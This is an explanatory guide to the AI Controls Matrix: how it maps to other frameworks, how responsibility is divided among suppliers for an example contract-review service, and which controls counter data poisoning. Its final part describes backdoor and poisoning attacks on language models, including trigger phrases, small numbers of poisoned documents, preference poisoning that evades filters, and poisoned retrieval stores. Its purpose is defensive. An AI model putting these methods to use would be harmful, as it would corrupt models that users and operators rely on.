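| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 | 112 | 85 | 20% |
| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | Lower | 18 | 119 | 110 | 7% |

Every row adds up to 247 because the mapping checks each AICM control against the other text. "No gap" means the other text covers the control, and "full gap" means the other text has no equivalent. The figures therefore show how much of the AICM the other text covers, but not the reverse.

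The two can differ widely. Suppose one catalogue has 10 controls, all of which also appear in a catalogue of 100. The large catalogue covers 100% of the small one, but the small one covers only 10% of the large one. The 20% for the AI Act therefore doesn't show how far the AICM would take a company towards compliance. To find that out, someone would have to go through the Act article by article and look for each duty in the AICM.

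Bregkou says the large gaps are expected. NIST's documents are risk frameworks and leave infrastructure security to companion documents such as SP 800-53. The AI Act focuses on duties specific to AI, such as transparency and human oversight, and doesn't prescribe how to protect a data centre. Of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps, 97 are ordinary enterprise controls that it leaves to its companion standards. The Alliance regards the other seven as real additions, including AIS-15 on prompt injection and MDS-13 on saving models in a safe file format.

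These explanations are reasonable, but the Alliance applies them unevenly, and it is rating other frameworks against its own matrix. AIUC-1 has more full gaps than the AI Act but gets a higher rating, mainly because the Alliance excuses what AIUC-1 leaves to other standards. NIST's framework also leaves infrastructure to another document, but it gets the lowest rating. AIC4 relies on C5 for general cloud security, and its 210 matches are hard to explain unless the mapping included C5 too. Without the 97 excused controls, AIUC-1 would fully cover 70 of the remaining 150, or 47%.

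The ISO 42001 figures are also odd because they show only five full gaps in the whole matrix, even though the AICM covers subjects some distance from AI governance. Version 1.0.3 had 50 controls on data centres, encryption and endpoint devices. If version 1.1 has about as many, at least 45 of them were fully or partially matched to ISO 42001. The mapping may have credited broad clauses on managing risks and resources, or counted ISO 27001 as a companion. A clause that requires a company to treat its risks does cover encryption in a sense, but it lacks the detail an engineer needs to configure a key store.

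### A certified company adopts the AICM

If the contract-review company already holds an ISO 42001 certificate and now wants to follow the AICM, it has 145 controls to confirm, 97 to extend and 5 to build from scratch, according to the crosswalk. These are upper limits, since some controls are entirely its suppliers' responsibility.

An employee links each of the 145 controls to the procedure and records that the company already has. If the certificate's scope covers product development but not the live service, those records may be about the wrong systems.

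Most of the work is likely to be in the 97 partial gaps, but the total gives little idea of how much, because a partial gap may be a missing detail or most of a safeguard. Suppose MDS-08, the control on model checksums, is among them, and the company's ISO procedure has a manager approve each model before release. The approval alone doesn't meet MDS-08, but the company can keep that step, add the checksum calculation to its release script and name an engineer to investigate any mismatch.

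A company that started with the AICM and then sought ISO 42001 certification could not use the same figures. ISO 42001 has its own requirements for how managers set objectives and review the system, and a crosswalk that starts from the AICM's rows omits any that the AICM lacks. The certificate would also give the company a route into STAR for AI, the Alliance's assurance programme.

### Why two crosswalks do not make a third

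Crosswalks cannot always be joined together. Even if ISO 42001 matches much of the AICM, and the AICM matches parts of the AI Act, an ISO 42001 certificate does not necessarily cover those parts of the Act.

ISO 42001 fully covers 145 of the AICM's 247 controls, and the AI Act fully covers 50. These totals don't show how much the two overlap, because they could have anywhere from none to all 50 of those controls in common. The row-by-row spreadsheet can show which controls they share, but it omits any duty in the Act that has no counterpart in the AICM.

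Partial matches make the problem worse, because each link can depend on a different part of the text. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. This is a reasonable partial match for MDS-08, which requires comparing checksums. ETSI places its requirement under a principle about documentation, and that principle could reasonably be matched to the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Together, the two links suggest that the Act's documentation duty covers integrity checks, even though a developer could document a system fully without ever comparing a checksum.

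OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, starts from threats instead, matching 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. This helps a company worried about a particular attack, but two controls listed for the same vulnerability may not be interchangeable, since one might block the attack and the other might require a report afterwards.

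Crosswalks also go out of date. The Alliance's AIUC-1 mapping is for the second-quarter 2026 edition, and its NIST mapping is for a framework that NIST is now replacing.

A crosswalk compares the texts of frameworks, so even a perfect, current match doesn't show whether a company has implemented the controls. If two catalogues both require encrypted backups, the crosswalk shows no gap, even for a company whose backups are unencrypted. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) finds a similar weakness in two of the frameworks themselves, the AI RMF and the machine-learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which have no mechanism for turning verifiable evidence into reproducible security results. The paper proposes such a mechanism, so its finding is not disinterested, but its description of the AI RMF agrees with Bregkou's.

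### A study of what frameworks omit

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, tried to measure how well AI frameworks work as security guidance. They chose the AI RMF, the UK data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. None of the three is a catalogue of security controls, but the researchers were concerned that organisations use them as if they were.

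Five researchers read each document line by line and noted every provision that could weaken security if followed as written. Their agreement was high (0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect). They rated each concern for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then checked a subset of the concerns, weighted towards the most serious, and kept a concern only if at least three of them supported it.

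The researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in the AI RMF, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. In their summary, they report that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and the toolkit leaves 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. The figure for ALTAI is 75%.

The formula for these percentages divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the number of all concerns found in the same document. It doesn't use a list of threats that a framework should cover, so 69.23% is not the share of AI threats that NIST missed. The paper's own counts also give lower and nearly equal results. Concerns rated high or extremely high made up 49 of 78 in the AI RMF (63%), 19 of 30 in the toolkit (63%), and 17 of 28 in ALTAI (61%). Madhavan and colleagues revised the paper in July 2025 but kept the headline figures.

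Two of the other measures are even less informative. The "root cause vulnerability score" is the share of total risk that comes from one type of cause, such as ambiguous wording. The shares in any document add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. The AI RMF and the toolkit have four causes each and an average of 0.25, while ALTAI has three and an average of 0.33. The "attack vector potential index" is high when most concerns have the same cause. ALTAI scores highest, at 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns come from under-defined processes, and it would score about the same if all 28 were trivial.

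The line-by-line reading is more useful than the arithmetic because readers can look up the passages and judge for themselves. In the AI RMF, 32 concerns came from under-defined processes and 20 from ambiguous wording, such as the undefined term "acceptable limits". Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for concerns they had missed, that the risk ratings were subjective, and that they examined each document in isolation, whereas a real organisation would have other safeguards.

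They did not examine the AICM. A similar reading of its 247 controls would be useful and probably pick out the words "as necessary" in AIS-09.

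## Setting the scope and dividing responsibility

Bregkou describes four steps for using the AICM: scope, select, implement and assess. The first two are desk work, and a company can do them in this order:

1. List its AI systems, models, data stores and suppliers.
2. Decide which role it has for each of them.
3. Go through the controls, set aside those that do not apply and record why.
4. Name an owner for every control that remains.

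The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, published a similar method in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework allows 30 days for this groundwork and schedules the inventory for the first week.

### The inventory

The contract-review service is small enough to list in full. Suppose the company has 20 employees and sells to the legal departments of larger firms. Its inventory might look like this:

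- Systems: the web application, the filtering gateway, and the plugin that saves or sends marked-up contracts.
- Models: the hosted foundation model and the version fine-tuned on customers' old contracts. The fine-tuned weights stay on the host's servers, where the company's release script can request a checksum but can't copy the file.
- Data stores: the uploaded contracts, the fine-tuning set, a retrieval store with each customer's standard clauses, a cache and the logs.
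- Suppliers: the model host, the public cloud that runs the application, and the firms that those two rely on.

The list should also include systems outside the live service. The intruders at Fireworks came in through a supplier's development machines, which an inventory of production endpoints would have missed. The contract-review company should therefore add the computer its engineers use to prepare fine-tuning examples. CoSAI also recommends listing systems that are still being planned.

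### Five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) has a definition for each role:

- A cloud service provider delivers the infrastructure that hosts AI systems.
- A model provider develops, trains and distributes foundation models or fine-tuned ones.
- An orchestrated service provider supplies platforms that integrate models into a business and govern their use.
- An application provider builds the product that people use on top of a model.
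- An AI customer uses any of these services and is responsible for the controls inside its own organisation.

One company can have several roles at once. The contract-review company is an application provider to the legal departments and a customer of the model host. It is arguably also a model provider, because it has a model fine-tuned for its use. The definition requires a model provider to distribute the model, which this company doesn't do, but nobody else can account for the contracts in the fine-tuning set. Its gateway and retrieval store are orchestrated services, so its engineers should also read the guidelines for orchestrated service providers.

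*The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, compares a company in this position to a car dealership that sets rental terms for its own customers. The company has to follow the model host's acceptable-use policy and make sure its customers' use doesn't break it. Its terms with the legal departments therefore have to include every ban in the host's policy.

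Some parties fit the five roles less neatly. Fireworks runs models for other companies, so it is closer to an orchestrated service provider than a model provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) lists secure model serving and tenant separation among its priorities for risk assessment, and both matter for a host like Fireworks.

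The AICM also has no role for data providers, who under CoSAI are responsible for tracking where data came from and classifying it. A legal department that hands over old contracts for fine-tuning is a data provider in this sense, although in the AICM it is only a customer. The other party to each contract may never have agreed to this use, so the company should ask each legal department to confirm that it may share the documents.

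### Setting controls aside

Once the company has settled its roles, it can go through the 247 controls. MDS-12, for example, covers the risks of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The company uses a proprietary model, so it can write "not applicable: no open models in use" and add that it will reconsider if it changes supplier, because the new model might be open.

A control still applies to the service when a supplier is expected to carry it out, so the company should not drop it. Someone at the company has to check whether the supplier does.

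STA-05 requires organisations to state who owns each AICM control and whether it applies, so the controls they exclude need an entry too. The AICM calls this division of work the Shared Security Responsibility Model (SSRM). The Alliance's guidelines for STA-02 also expand SSRM as "Supply Chain Security Risk Management", which is a different subject. A company that follows that wording could end up with a policy on vetting suppliers but no record of who is responsible for each control.

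### Owned, shared and inherited controls

Each remaining control is owned, shared or inherited. The company owns a control if it does all the work itself, shares it if it and another party each have a defined part, and inherits it if a supplier does the work and the company relies on the result. For example, the locks on the cloud provider's data centre are an inherited control. The company can't inspect them every week, but it can read the provider's audit report.

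Shared controls cause the most trouble because two parties can agree to share a control without agreeing on who is responsible for each part. CoSAI's rule is that every component and activity should have exactly one accountable party. A shared control should therefore be divided into tasks, each assigned to one party.

CoSAI's summary matrix is a poor guide to how responsibility is divided. It marks every layer as provider-managed under every arrangement, even the application layer of a system that a customer runs on rented servers, where the customer has full accountability according to CoSAI's legend. The more detailed tables in the appendix are clearer.

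The division of responsibility depends heavily on how a company gets its model. If the contract-review company only sent requests to an endpoint, it would inherit the controls on training and the weights, but it would still be responsible for its filters, permissions and system prompt. CoSAI treats retrieved documents as a shared responsibility on a managed platform, so the company and the platform provider would have to agree on who checks them.

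Fine-tuning adds more work than a small team might expect. In its guidelines, the Cloud Security Alliance marks MDS-01, the control on training pipeline security, as "Not Applicable" for application providers, but lists nine measures under it for model providers, including a list of trusted code sources, multi-factor authentication and a plan for incidents in the pipeline.

CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it, but elsewhere it assigns fine-tuning decisions to the platform's customer. For the contract-review service, it would be sensible to make the company accountable for the contracts it chose and the host accountable for the machines that run the fine-tuning job.

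If the company hosted the model itself, it would also have to scan the model file, verify its signature and protect the weights. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* makes the customer responsible for securing the weights and the interface around them, and adds that the cloud provider is generally not responsible for flaws in a model the customer chose. Oracle sells cloud services, so it benefits from this division, but CoSAI divides responsibility in much the same way. The advantage of self-hosting is that the company would no longer have to send its customers' contracts to another firm's endpoint.

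The plugin's autonomy can also shift responsibility. CoSAI grades agents from L0 (information only) to L5 (fully autonomous). If a lawyer starts each action, the plugin is L1 and the legal department is accountable for the result. If the plugin plans the steps and carries them out after a lawyer approves them, it is L2 and accountability moves to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer shares accountability with the agent's provider, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party.

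### Ten controls across four parties

The next table applies these ideas to the contract-review service. The assignments are inferences from the controls' wording and the Alliance's guidelines, and a different contract could change several of them.

| Control | Legal department | Contract-review company | Model host | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOG-13, physical access logs | Its own offices | Its own office; inherits the rest | Its own sites, or inherits from its cloud | Data centres |
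| MDS-01, training pipeline security | Not applicable | Fine-tuning contracts and preparation code | Training and fine-tuning machines | Tools for storing credentials and logging activity |
| MDS-02, scanning of model files | Not applicable | Inherits; asks for results | Scans after each round of training | Not applicable |
| MDS-04, documentation requirements | Not applicable | Fine-tuned version and filters | Foundation model | Not applicable |
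| MDS-07, model hardening | Not applicable | Adds hostile examples to the fine-tuning set | Hardens and tests the model | Not applicable |
| MDS-08, model checksums | Asks the company for evidence | Requests and compares checksums at release | Calculates and records checksums | Not applicable |
| Input checks (AIS domain) | Reports odd results | Filters uploads and retrieved text | Filters requests at the endpoint | Not applicable |
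| LOG-15, input monitoring | Reviews its staff's use | Records requests | Depends on the contract | Records access to its own services |
| SEF-03, incident response plan | Its own plan | Its own plan; notifies customers | Its own plan; notifies the company | Its own plan; notifies the company |
| STA-08, supplier inventory | Lists the company | Lists the host and cloud provider | Lists its own suppliers | Lists its own suppliers |

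Every party has its own version of the last two controls. In the STA-08 row, each party lists its direct suppliers, so a legal department would not learn about the model host unless the company shared its list. The Alliance recommends that all parties help build and check an inventory in both directions.

### A log that nobody keeps

LOG-15 requires organisations to "log and monitor all input events (content and metadata)". The Alliance assigns this task to all actors, so each can easily assume that another has done it.

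Suppose a legal department finds a clause from another customer's contract in its results. To trace the leak, investigators need the exact text that reached the model, including the retrieved passages. The legal department has only the file it uploaded. The contract-review company recorded the time and user of each request but not the text, because it assumed the model host had a copy. The host kept nothing, as it had promised the company when they signed their agreement. The cloud provider carried encrypted traffic that it couldn't read.

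CoSAI describes a dispute over responsibility after a prompt injection attack on a customer-service chatbot. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model's limitations. CoSAI would resolve this by asking which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one. That works better if the parties have agreed beforehand who is responsible for each control.

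To prevent the missing log, it would have been enough to ask before signing who keeps the full text of each request, for how long, and how quickly the others can get it during an incident. STA-11 requires service agreements to cover logging, incident communication, change management and the right to audit, among other things. In its guidelines for STA-11, the Alliance calls these the "STA-10" provisions, probably because the controls were numbered differently before. The contract could say that the host keeps nothing and the company keeps the full text for 30 days.

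The company would then hold a store of very sensitive text. It should give only a few people access to the store and keep it separate from its ordinary logs, from which LOG-08 requires it to remove sensitive data.

A tabletop exercise can test the arrangement. Under STA-13, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) include one in which a supplier reports an incident. Asking for the log during the exercise will show whether it exists. The contract also has to cover compensation and repair, because CoSAI's framework assigns accountability but leaves the consequences to contracts, policy and the law.

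### Model documentation

The model documentation should contain much of what the parties need to know about one another's work. Its main document is usually a model card, which describes a model, its intended uses and its limits. MDS-03 requires procedures for writing, approving and updating the documentation. MDS-04 requires a minimum standard for its contents, and MDS-05 requires checks that it still matches the current model.

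Under MDS-04, the Alliance gives model providers a list of 12 headings, including example inputs and outputs, the model's owner and source, its test results, a change log, the structure of the training data, and privacy and security concerns. Application providers get one instruction: "Document any applied guardrails or input/output filtering."

The difference is reasonable, since an application provider that had no part in training can't describe the training data. The contract-review company needs to follow both sets of guidelines. The host's card covers the foundation model, but fine-tuning may have changed the model's behaviour and the gateway changes what users see, so a legal department that received only the host's card would be reading about a somewhat different product from the one it uses.

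For MDS-05, the Alliance recommends comparing the model card with the actual model, rerunning the example inputs and reviewing the test results. Updates to the model, its interface or the software it depends on should trigger a new check. The company can do some of these checks through the endpoint. It can't verify the host's account of the original training data that way, so it has to ask for evidence.

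The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for customers mark all three documentation controls "Not Applicable." This is odd, because customers need the information to decide whether they can rely on a service. The Alliance does recommend under STA-01 that customers demand and review a supplier's risk documentation, but a legal department that read only the Model Security domain would miss this. The three controls also don't clearly require a provider to give customers its model card. The contract should therefore name the documents the customer will receive and the changes that require new ones.

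### How a company loses governance

Loss of governance can occur without an attacker. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The contract-review company could also break its promises if nobody recorded its AI use or a model changed without notice.

Unrecorded use of AI services is often called shadow AI. An engineer at the company might paste a customer's contract into a public chatbot to find out why the service misread a clause. The contract has then gone to a firm that is not in the company's inventory and has no agreement with it, even though no intruder was involved. CoSAI makes the organisation itself accountable for detecting such use. It suggests measures such as monitoring network traffic for calls to AI services and tracking departments' spending on subscriptions. Neither would detect an employee using a free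 chatbot on their own phone, so the company also needs a clear rule about customer documents and an approved tool that is good enough for the job.

The Alliance's STA-08 guidelines recommend that customers list departmental subscriptions, tools employees bought themselves and other shadow use, with the approval status of each. CoSAI adds that a company should decide when a casual tool becomes an official system, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data are and how much the business depends on it.

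The supplier hosting a model can silently replace it without changing the endpoint's address, so earlier test results no longer apply to the model in use. The application provider should then repeat its MDS-05 checks, but it may not know that the model has changed.

The Alliance recommends that customers require change notifications from their suppliers and plan how to return to an earlier version if an update fails their checks. The contract-review company can also ask the host to keep it on a specific model version, a practice known as pinning. It will eventually have to upgrade, because hosts withdraw old versions and an old version may lack later safety improvements.

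The company can also look for unannounced changes, for example by running the same 200 risky clauses through the service every week. Because a model's answers vary a little from run to run, the number of clauses it finds is more informative than its exact wording. If the service usually finds about 184 of the clauses and one week finds only 160, the company should ask the host what has changed. Small changes, or changes in behaviour that the clauses don't test, could still go unnoticed.

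### Is this too much for a small firm?

Selecting controls by role can reduce the load on a company with 20 employees, which may reasonably feel that the full set of 247 is meant for larger organizations. The reduction depends on the company's role. In the Model Security domain, according to the Alliance's guidelines, customers have work under only 3 of the 13 controls: asking for evidence of integrity checks, setting reliability targets and assessing open models. Application providers have work under 11, and model providers under 12.

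So the reply is strong for a legal department but weak for the contract-review company, which has several roles. Inheriting controls from suppliers helps the company more. For instance, it has no data centre, so it can rely on its suppliers for most of the Datacenter Security domain, although it still has to obtain and read the evidence.

The paperwork is manageable. If it takes five minutes to decide whether a control applies, all 247 decisions take about 20 hours. Many domains also begin with an almost identically worded control that requires written policies, and a small firm can meet these controls with one document that has a section for each subject. CoSAI's template for a governance committee is less suitable because its six positions would occupy nearly a third of the company's staff, although one person can fill several positions.

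STA-11 calls for "mutually-agreed" terms, but a small customer may lack the bargaining power to negotiate with a large model host, which may offer only its standard contract, without a right to audit. The customer can then rely on an independent auditor's report, choose another host, or record the gap and have a manager accept the risk.

The company can also reduce the work by changing the design. If retrieval alone gives good enough results, the company can skip fine-tuning. It would then no longer be a model provider, and its customers' old contracts would stay out of the model's weights.

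## Controls against data poisoning

Suppose someone slips a few hundred doctored contracts into the contract-review company's fine-tuning set. Each contains an unusual phrase beside a clause that removes the customer's right to compensation, and the clause is labeled safe. After fine-tuning, the service still flags such clauses, except when the phrase is present. This is called a backdoor attack, and the phrase is its trigger.

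Burke and colleagues count accidental errors as poisoning, so an annotator who mislabels 300 clauses by mistake has poisoned the set. This broad definition suits customers, who get bad advice whether or not the errors were deliberate, but it makes the control easier to satisfy on paper. A company could remove duplicates, hire a second annotator and truthfully report that it deletes bad data every month, yet have no defence against deliberate poisoning. Attackers can test their data against public filters in advance, so checks that catch honest mistakes may miss it. An auditor should therefore ask which checks would catch data that someone had altered on purpose.

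### How little poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger was followed by random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

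For the largest models, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models much harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, a company can't rely on clean data to dilute the poisoned data.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

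The figure of 250 comes from one simple attack, so it does not show that 100 poisoned documents would be safe. The experiments also left open whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies of pretraining poisoning tested only what models write, not what agents do. That gap matters for a service whose plugin can send contracts to the other party.

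### Collection, curation and storage

DSP-20, on provenance, requires an organisation to "document and trace data sources". For the contract-review company, the evidence would be a record of which legal department supplied each contract, who labelled it and what changes anyone made. If a contract turns out to be poisoned, the company can use the record to find others from the same source, though the record can't prove that any contract is free of poisoning.

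DSP-20 also requires organisations to make the data source available "according to legal and regulatory requirements". If no law requires the model host to disclose its sources, the company may learn little about the web text used to train the foundation model.

Some public datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so anyone who buys a listed address can change what later users download. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, this way for around $60. Comparing each download with a checksum recorded when its address was listed would reveal the change. The Cloud Security Alliance's DSP-20 guidelines recommend checksums or digital signatures for incoming data.

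Attackers can also poison training data by posting comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages, then replaced some with poison in a simulation. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the replacements, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for form, language and quality. Together, these rates give each page about a 0.13% chance of carrying a poisoned comment into the training set. This is low, but an attacker can automate the posting.

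The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they did not detect the poison itself, since pages with ordinary comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%). Having a model rewrite the text removed cruder attacks, such as gibberish, but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

Quality filters are therefore weak evidence for DSP-21, which requires measures "to prevent data poisoning in AI models and continuously detect such". The Alliance's guidelines recommend vetting sources, logging who submits or changes data, and setting alerts for unusual shifts in the data's statistics. An auditor can ask for the vetting records, the alert thresholds, and proof that someone investigated the alerts. A digital signature helps confirm who sent a file but does not rule out poisoning, because a customer can sign a doctored contract.

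DSP-24 reads in full, "Ensure training-data differentiation and relevance to the intended use of the AI Model." It doesn't define "differentiation", though the guidelines suggest varied data without too much repetition. The control is mostly about quality. The Cloud Security Alliance gives auditors of model providers 18 checks for DSP-24, of which seven concern bias or fairness and none mentions poisoning. The control can still reduce the attacker's options. If the company accepts only commercial contracts from known customers and records why it needs each source, comments from the web can't enter its fine-tuning set.

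Once the company has approved the data, DSP-23 requires it to "regularly validate the consistency and conformity of training, fine-tuning or augmentation data", keep numbered versions and prevent unauthorised changes. This produces a change log that gives the reason and approver for each change, and a record linking each dataset version to the models trained on it. As with model files, checksums can reveal later changes to the dataset, but not whether it was clean when the company approved it.

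### What a random check can find

Suppose a training set of a million documents contains 250 bad ones, and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random. Each has a 99.975% chance of being clean. The chance that all of them are clean is 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 78%, so the reviewer has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one bad document. Raising that to 95% takes about 12,000 documents, or 200 hours of reading at one minute each.

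For large sets, the number of randomly chosen documents reviewers must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one is roughly three times the size of the set divided by the number of bad documents. If attackers need about 250 documents regardless of the set's size, only the reviewers' work grows with the set. The largest models in the experiment by Souly and colleagues were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million of them for a 95% chance.

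The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only half, they need to check about 24,000 documents from the set of a million. Finding one bad document still leaves the other 249 in the set. To find those, the reviewers have to work out what the bad documents have in common, such as a phrase or a supplier, and search for it.

Provenance records can greatly reduce the work of finding poisoned documents. Suppose a company collected a million documents, 10,000 from each of 100 suppliers, and all 250 poisoned ones came from a single new supplier. If the company checks new suppliers first, reading 120 randomly chosen documents from that supplier gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is poisoned.

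Random checks are much better at finding common mistakes than a small number of planted documents. If annotators mislabelled 1% of the documents, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an error. The same sample has only a 7% chance of including at least one of 250 documents planted among a million. The contract-review company may not need to sample, since a small team can read a fine-tuning set of 3,000 short examples in full.

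### Training and fine-tuning

MDS-01 requires "policies, procedures, and technical measures that ensure the security of the Training Pipeline", meaning the code and machines that turn data into a model. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends code reviews and dividing the pipeline into segments, each with its own protections. In its guidelines on access, it also recommends separate roles for loading data, developing models and deploying them. With separate roles, an employee who can add a contract to the fine-tuning set can't also deploy the resulting model.

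These measures give auditors access logs, code review records and pipeline settings to inspect. They also make it harder to switch the data or alter the training script after approval. They do little against a poisoned contract that a customer submits in the usual way, because the pipeline will process it like any other.

Reading training data may not reveal that it has been poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested an attack in which an attacker secretly instructs a "teacher" model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it writes short answers to ordinary questions. The attacker then discards every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked harmless (one converted a temperature to Fahrenheit), but other models fine-tuned on them still picked up the preference. When the target was Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded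 6% of the time in one model, 74% in another and 96% in a third, compared with 0% after training on clean data.

None of the 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped the attack, although one was a baseline that deleted 10% of the examples at random. It was not enough to have a model paraphrase every answer, or to tell another model exactly how the attack worked and have it filter the data. A classifier trained to sort examples into clean data and four kinds of poison was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A person who read 12,000 such answers would probably find nothing wrong.

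However, the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Clean data therefore dilutes this attack, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. Most of the experiments used sets that were entirely poisoned. The companies most at risk are those that get a whole training set from one supplier or have an untrusted model write it. Choosing the supplier carefully is likely to protect them more than filtering the examples.

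Later training can also weaken earlier poison. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, then fine-tuned them on clean instruction-following examples. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. This is encouraging, but the poison was a mild preference and the models were far smaller than those in commercial services.

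### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests are bad at finding backdoors. In the study by Souly and colleagues, poisoned fine-tuned models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. The contract-review service could find the usual number of risky clauses in its weekly test and still miss every clause containing the trigger.

Testing can also miss accidental errors when the test contracts come from the same batch as the training contracts, because both may contain the same wrong labels and the model will score well for repeating them. The company should have different people label a separate set of test contracts, preferably from other customers.

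The Cloud Security Alliance recommends in its control on adversarial threats (MDS-06) that model providers also assess how vulnerable the data pipeline is to poisoning. The evidence that a provider has done so is a test plan and results for a named version of the model.

Draganov and colleagues tried several ways of questioning a trained model. In one, an automated auditor interviewed the model and a second model judged the transcript. In another, the researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue, which was possible only for models with public weights. These audits sometimes exposed the poisoning but worked less well on models with a trigger.

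Other methods compare a model's behaviour with a small set of clean data or look for signs of poisoning inside the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such defences, applied after training, need access to the model's internals. The contract-review company has no such access, so it would have to ask the model host to run the defences and share the results.

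### Retrieval stores

The threat taxonomy limits data poisoning to training data, but a false document in a retrieval store can cause similar harm without any training. DSP-23 is the clearest control for this, because its term "augmentation data" can reasonably include the documents that a service retrieves. The checks that the Alliance gives auditors of model providers for DSP-23 mention only training and fine-tuning data, so the company should ask its auditor to include the retrieval store.

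An attacker may need very few documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents for each targeted question. The other documents in the store offer little protection because the search is designed to retrieve the documents that best match the question.

Random checks are a poor way to find a few bad documents. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of five, a reviewer would have to read about 45% of the document store, almost regardless of its size. It is better to check each document when someone adds it. For example, the company can let only named employees of a legal department change its standard clauses and require a second person to approve each change. It can also keep each customer's documents separate. If someone adds a false clause, the company can use the change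 log to find out who did it. Deleting the clause takes effect at once if the company also clears cached answers. Hidden instructions in retrieved text need further controls while the service is running.

### Retraining on user feedback

Burke and colleagues recommend using user feedback to guide retraining during the delivery stage, which means any user's feedback could become training data. A seller's lawyer may mark a low cap on damages as acceptable, while a buyer's lawyer would call the same clause risky. If the company trains on whichever opinion it receives most often, it can skew the service even if every user is honest.

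The company can hold new feedback in a separate area until a reviewer approves it. Because the number of bad examples may matter more than their share of the data, the company can also limit how many examples each account contributes. A limit of 10 per training round would force an attacker who needed 250 bad examples to use at least 25 accounts. DSP-15 also requires the data owner's authorisation before a company uses live data outside the live service.

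The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the company logs the inputs to retraining (LOG-15) and treats a missing record of a retraining run as an anomaly (LOG-14).

MDS-10 requires continuous monitoring for "sudden shifts or unexpected changes in predictions", but biased feedback may work too slowly to cause a sudden shift. If the company compares each monthly version only with the previous one, twelve changes of 1% can each look harmless. The company should also compare every version with a fixed version from before the first retraining.

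### Which controls prevent, detect or help afterwards

The next table lists each control's main use against deliberate poisoning. Several have more than one use, and how well the controls work depends on what the company does in practice.

| Control | Main use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-20, provenance | Helps afterwards; guides checks | A known source can supply bad data |
| DSP-21, poisoning | Prevents through vetting; detects through alerts | Poison may look like normal data |
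| DSP-23, integrity | Prevents and detects changes after approval | The approved data may already be bad |
| DSP-24, relevance | Prevents by excluding unneeded sources | Relevant documents can be false |
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Prevents tampering during training | Does little about bad data from approved sources |
| MDS-06, threat assessment | Detects some poisoned models | Testers may not know the trigger |
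| MDS-10, monitoring | Detects changes in the running service | A backdoor may stay inactive for months |
| LOG-15, input logs | Helps afterwards | Logging doesn't block anything |

The company should focus first on preventing poisoning of its fine-tuning and retrieval data, because it can control who adds data and the datasets are small enough to check. It can't control or check the foundation model's original training data this way, so there it depends on the host's controls and its own tests.

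Recovery depends largely on the records linking dataset versions to model versions. If the company discovers a poisoned batch, it can use these records to identify which models to withdraw. It can then return to an earlier version, remove the batch and fine-tune again from the original foundation model. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data is less reliable, since this weakened a backdoor only slowly in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

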